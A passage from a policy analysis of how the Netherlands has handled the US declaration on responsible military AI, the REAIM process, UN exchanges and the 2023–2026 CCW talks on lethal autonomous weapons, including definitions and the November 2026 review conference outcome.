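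Much of the REAIM text repeats what the United States had proposed in the declaration, including legal reviews, testing against defined uses and training for operators. Other parts go further, saying that states should keep audit trails, with mechanisms for reporting incidents, and should explore visits to each other's facilities where national security allows. The text also encourages states to name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. It takes note of both UN resolutions on military AI, including the one the United States had opposed two months earlier. Any of these provisions could have deterred the United States, but so could its wider dispute with Europe.

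### Whether the United States still upholds the declaration

The United States made two official statements on military AI at the UN in the autumn of 2025. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, claimed that the country set the "global gold standard" for responsible military use of AI. Its explanation of vote made a similar claim and supported it by pointing out that the US armed forces were the first to publish a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. Neither statement mentioned the declaration, although an American initiative with 58 endorsing states would have strengthened the claim, so they leave open whether the United States still supports it.

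The United States did not renounce the declaration. In its explanation of vote, it welcomed engagement with other nations on military AI "outside the UN", a description that fits the declaration.

Outside experts say the work has stopped. A week after the summit in A Coruña, Horowitz and Kahn suggested in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that REAIM could take over some of the capacity-building "previously done" under the declaration. Just Security's article described the American efforts as suspended, but did not give a date or quote an official. The United States most likely stopped running the process without formally withdrawing from the declaration.

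Each endorsing state made its commitments individually, so the Dutch commitment to implement the measures still stands even though the United States has lost interest. The commitment to continue discussions is more at risk because someone has to organise them, although the 2024 plan was for endorsing states other than the United States to host the plenaries.

### The exchanges in Geneva

The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The UN disarmament office convened them with the Netherlands and South Korea, NDTV reported. The United States, one of the main users of military AI, did not attend. Klare (2026) noted in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that American forces had used an AI system called Maven earlier that year to help identify targets in Iran.

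The participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information exchanges, but did not reach a consensus. Russia firmly opposed binding measures and would accept a UN dialogue only if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. China supported a new UN process, as did most of the other states. Many of them favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join.

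In December 2025 the Dutch ministers had expected the exchanges to determine the direction of future norms, but the exchanges mostly produced an agreement to hold more. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider next steps for the General Assembly's autumn session. Neither Klare nor Just Security reported what the Dutch delegation said.

Just Security wrote that the current US administration would almost certainly not take part in any UN process on military AI. This is awkward for the Netherlands, whose ministers had written in May that new agreements on military AI can be effective only if the states developing the most advanced systems take part. Just Security suggested that a consensus rule, like the one in the CCW, might make the United States and Russia more willing to join.

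## How the declaration fits with the Dutch two-tier approach

The Netherlands was promoting UN discussions on military AI in general while chairing the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where it wanted a treaty and the United States did not. The declaration would conflict with Dutch treaty policy if the declaration and a treaty set different requirements for the same weapon, or if supporting one made the other harder to achieve.

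### The Dutch position of April 2024

In 2022 the ministers had accepted a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law, but they had not listed any. The government became more specific in the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241*, which it wrote for a UN consultation on these weapons and dated 26 April 2024. It wanted a binding instrument, preferably a new CCW protocol, to spell out which weapons the ban covers. It suggested three categories:

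- weapons intended for use against civilians or civilian objects;
- weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, or that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- weapons whose design prevents a human from reasonably predicting and controlling their effects in the circumstances of use.

International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, whatever the technology, so most of what the ban adds is in the category on prediction and control. The government's example was a weapon that can change its own task or goal without human approval, including its rules of engagement (the orders on when and against whom it may use force). The government considered such weapons inherently unpredictable and outside any responsible chain of command, but wrote only that the ban "could" include them.

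All other autonomous weapons would need regulation. The Dutch characterisation of autonomous weapons is broad because it includes those that require human input after activation if that input is nominal, such as when an operator approves every target on the screen without looking.

For these weapons, the Netherlands listed possible measures: limits on the type and number of targets and on the time and area of operation; people who know what is happening where the weapon is operating; an intuitive interface; extensive testing and legal review; and training for everyone who works with the weapon. The measures a state must take would depend on the weapon, its surroundings and its user. The government did not propose a minimum for every weapon.

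| Subject | Dutch two-tier approach | Declaration (November 2023 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A binding ban, preferably in a CCW protocol, and further regulation of other autonomous weapons | Not binding |
| Scope | Autonomous weapon systems | Every military use of AI |
| Prohibitions | Three suggested categories | None |
| Human judgement and control | Required, at a level that depends on the context | "Appropriate care" by personnel; the introduction calls for a responsible human chain of command |
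| Checks on compliance | Testing and legal review by each state | Testing and legal review by each state, which also releases "appropriate information" |

The declaration and the Dutch approach overlap most in the second Dutch tier, where both rely on testing, legal review and training. They are also closer on compliance than their different legal force suggests. The Dutch government wanted a binding instrument partly so that states could enforce the ban, but its submission did not propose inspections or a duty to publish legal reviews. The main differences are the ban and the role of human judgement.

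### One munition under both policies

Suppose operators send a munition like the Harpy to search a set area for two hours. It may attack one radar whose signal matches one on a stored list of enemy signals, and it destroys itself if it finds none.

Under the Dutch policy, this munition is an autonomous weapon because it selects which radar to attack. The policy would probably not prohibit it, since its operators know what it will look for, where and for how long. They still need to know what else is in the area. If the enemy has parked the radar next to a block of flats, the operators may have to shrink the search area or not launch.

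The same precautions satisfy much of the declaration, assuming the munition's software counts as AI. The radar list gives the munition a well-defined use (measure H), and the limits on area and time are safeguards (measure J). The state would also have to review, test and document the weapon and train its operators. It could do most of this work once and use it for both policies.

If a new version of the software let the munition switch to command vehicles when it found no radar, or drop an instruction to keep away from a hospital, without human approval, the weapon might fall under the Dutch prohibition. The declaration contains no prohibition. Measures H and I might lead a cautious state not to field the weapon, because it is hard to define and test the uses of something that can change its own purpose. A less cautious state could define the use as "suppressing air defences", test the munition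 against several kinds of target, keep the self-destruct timer and maintain that it had followed all ten measures. Existing law would still apply, but the declaration sets no point at which safeguards are no longer enough.

The same manoeuvre exposes a gap in the Dutch example. If the commander's original order was to suppress air defences, a munition that moves from radars to command vehicles has arguably not changed its task. Only the wider test of prediction and control, or a limit on target types, would then cover it. The drafters of a protocol would have to decide how narrowly a commander must describe the task.

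The Netherlands can follow both the declaration and its own two-tier approach by following the stricter of the two, because the declaration does not oblige a state to keep a weapon that a treaty would prohibit.

### Whether the declaration gets in the way of a treaty

On paper, the declaration leaves room for a treaty, since endorsing states are to promote its measures elsewhere "without prejudice" to related discussions. In its 2024 submission, the Dutch government called the international discussions on military AI and on autonomous weapons "complementary and mutually beneficial", and it repeated this in April 2025.

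Its reason was that AI makes many autonomous functions possible. This is true, and better testing of military AI would help with any rules on autonomous weapons. But the overlap between the two subjects does not show that a voluntary text on military AI makes a treaty on autonomous weapons more likely.

The government also takes a different tone on the two subjects. In 2025 it wanted the governance of military AI to be flexible, to take account of states' different views on regulation and, within existing legal obligations, not to hamper innovation. It added that more human control does not necessarily make AI more responsible. This position is sensible for a category that ranges from missile defence to payroll, and it does not contradict a ban on a small class of weapons. However, opponents of a ban could use the same language to support their case.

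Critics have two concerns. One is fragmentation, the concern in the UN secretary-general's 2025 report that initiatives outside the UN could undermine more inclusive ones. This has not obviously happened with autonomous weapons, because the states that endorsed the declaration kept negotiating in the GGE. Supporters of a treaty make this complaint, but so did Russia in 2024, against the Dutch and South Korean resolution at the UN itself.

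The other, more serious worry is that the declaration could replace a treaty, as the Stop Killer Robots official suspected on the day of the launch. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States and Russia have both made clear they would prefer voluntary "guidelines" to a protocol, and the declaration is a ready-made example of a voluntary text.

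The United States opposed a treaty before it wrote the declaration, and endorsing the declaration did not stop other states from pressing for one. In October 2026 seven countries formally proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a CCW protocol (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). At least three of them, Austria, New Zealand and Panama, had endorsed the declaration. Israel, which opposed binding rules, had endorsed it too. Endorsing the declaration seems to have had little effect on what a state wanted in the treaty talks.

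### The Netherlands in the chair

In May 2023, three months after the declaration's launch and before the Netherlands became chair, its disarmament ambassador told the GGE that the country supported a legally binding document. He said there was "broad consensus emerging" on the two-tier approach and on human judgement and control as the main aim of regulation (in den Bosch, 2023, *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva*). He mentioned the summit in The Hague as a basis for norms on the "broader topic" of military AI, but did not mention the American declaration.

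Robert in den Bosch then chaired the group from 2024. States had told the GGE to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so he could draft provisions for a treaty but could not insist that the result be legally binding. He drafted them in a rolling text, which he revised after each round of comments. The version of 18 December 2025 recorded provisional agreement on its wording, with no part final until the whole text was (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). In January 2026 he also presented his changes to the CCW's observers, who include campaign groups and states outside the convention (Acheson, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, 2026).

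Human control was one of the hardest points. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a September 2025 debate over the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The Dutch government had used almost the same phrase five months earlier in its submission on military AI.

The dispute is partly about what the law already requires. The Netherlands argues that people need a certain level of judgement and control to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, so a treaty requiring it would specify existing law. The United States does not accept that the law already requires human judgement and control, so in its view such a treaty would create a new obligation. The declaration gives the Dutch position little support here, because the 2023 revision removed the direct call for human judgement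 from its measures.

At the same session, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands was not one of them, even though it had supported a binding document two years earlier and its own ambassador had drafted the text.

The most likely reason the Netherlands did not sign is that it chaired the GGE, although the government does not seem to have given a reason. A chair who needs the agreement of Russia and the United States can hardly sign a statement that his own draft is good enough to become a treaty. This explanation is weaker for October 2026, when the Netherlands was also not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations, because the GGE had finished its work in September. The Netherlands may have wanted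 to stay neutral until the review conference had decided what to do with the group's report, or it may have thought a one-year deadline unrealistic.

Support for the text grew without it, and by 4 September 2026 Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate on this basis, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. However, these states had backed the versions that existed between May 2025 and the start of the last session, and the group changed the text again before adopting it.

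### The text of September 2026

The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September. On the last day, American and Russian opposition still made diplomats doubt there would be any agreement, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The parties reached consensus overnight on a non-binding set of elements. *Consensus in Geneva* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reported that the Netherlands welcomed the consensus as a significant breakthrough.

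Others thought that consensus had required too many concessions. Løvold called the report "heavily watered-down" and blamed the United States and Russia. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, also reported that wording on human control and on protection had disappeared from the text. If so, the Dutch chair obtained consensus partly by giving up language that the Dutch government considered central to the second tier.

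The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon also changed. Before the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called the draft characterisation "workable and principled" and warned states not to narrow it (ICRC, 2026). The agreed version covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without an operator stepping in.

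The definition in the December 2025 draft did not include a condition about loss of life, and neither does the Dutch characterisation of 2024. Under that condition, a munition that seeks out radars would probably still qualify, since radars often have crews and the test is what the weapon is capable of. A state could more easily argue that a weapon built only to shoot down drones or missiles falls outside the definition. That might suit the Dutch, who were worried in 2022 about a definition that would include the Goalkeeper and the Patriot.

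The definition may have become wider in another respect. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the agreed text only requires them to be "operating together". In den Bosch told the delegates that the meaning was the same. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) disputes this with the example of a network in which one sensor detects a possible target, another node confirms it and a third attacks, and in which these roles change with the circumstances. Read literally, the new wording could make each sensor part of an autonomous weapon because it might contribute to an attack. Parties to the First Additional Protocol, such as the Netherlands, might then have to carry out a legal review of equipment that is not itself a weapon. It is unclear whether the delegates intended this.

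### The vote and the review conference

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. Løvold reported that the United States voted against, together with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. He named only the opponents, so the Netherlands either abstained or voted in favour, which would match its policy.

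Before the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed a compromise of 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, to end in a draft protocol. A clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028. Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and named the United States, Russia and Israel among those that resisted.

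Løvold tracked how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. The "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" and decide its legal force later. Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

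The deletion of "negotiate" attracted most of the attention, but the deletion of the reference to prohibitions and restrictions matters at least as much for the Dutch, because those are the two tiers of their approach. The parties now have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, but they have not agreed that it will prohibit or restrict any weapon, or that it will be binding.

Russia did most of the blocking in the final hours. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, attributed the weakened outcome to Russian opposition, while Løvold said the United States had also weakened the text and got what it wanted. Neither he nor Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported what the Dutch delegation argued for. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement"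 and acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively.

Løvold argues that states serious about rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. The Dutch government rejected that route in 2022 because it feared losing the major military powers. Those powers still take part in the CCW, but either Russia or the United States can again refuse a binding protocol in 2028.
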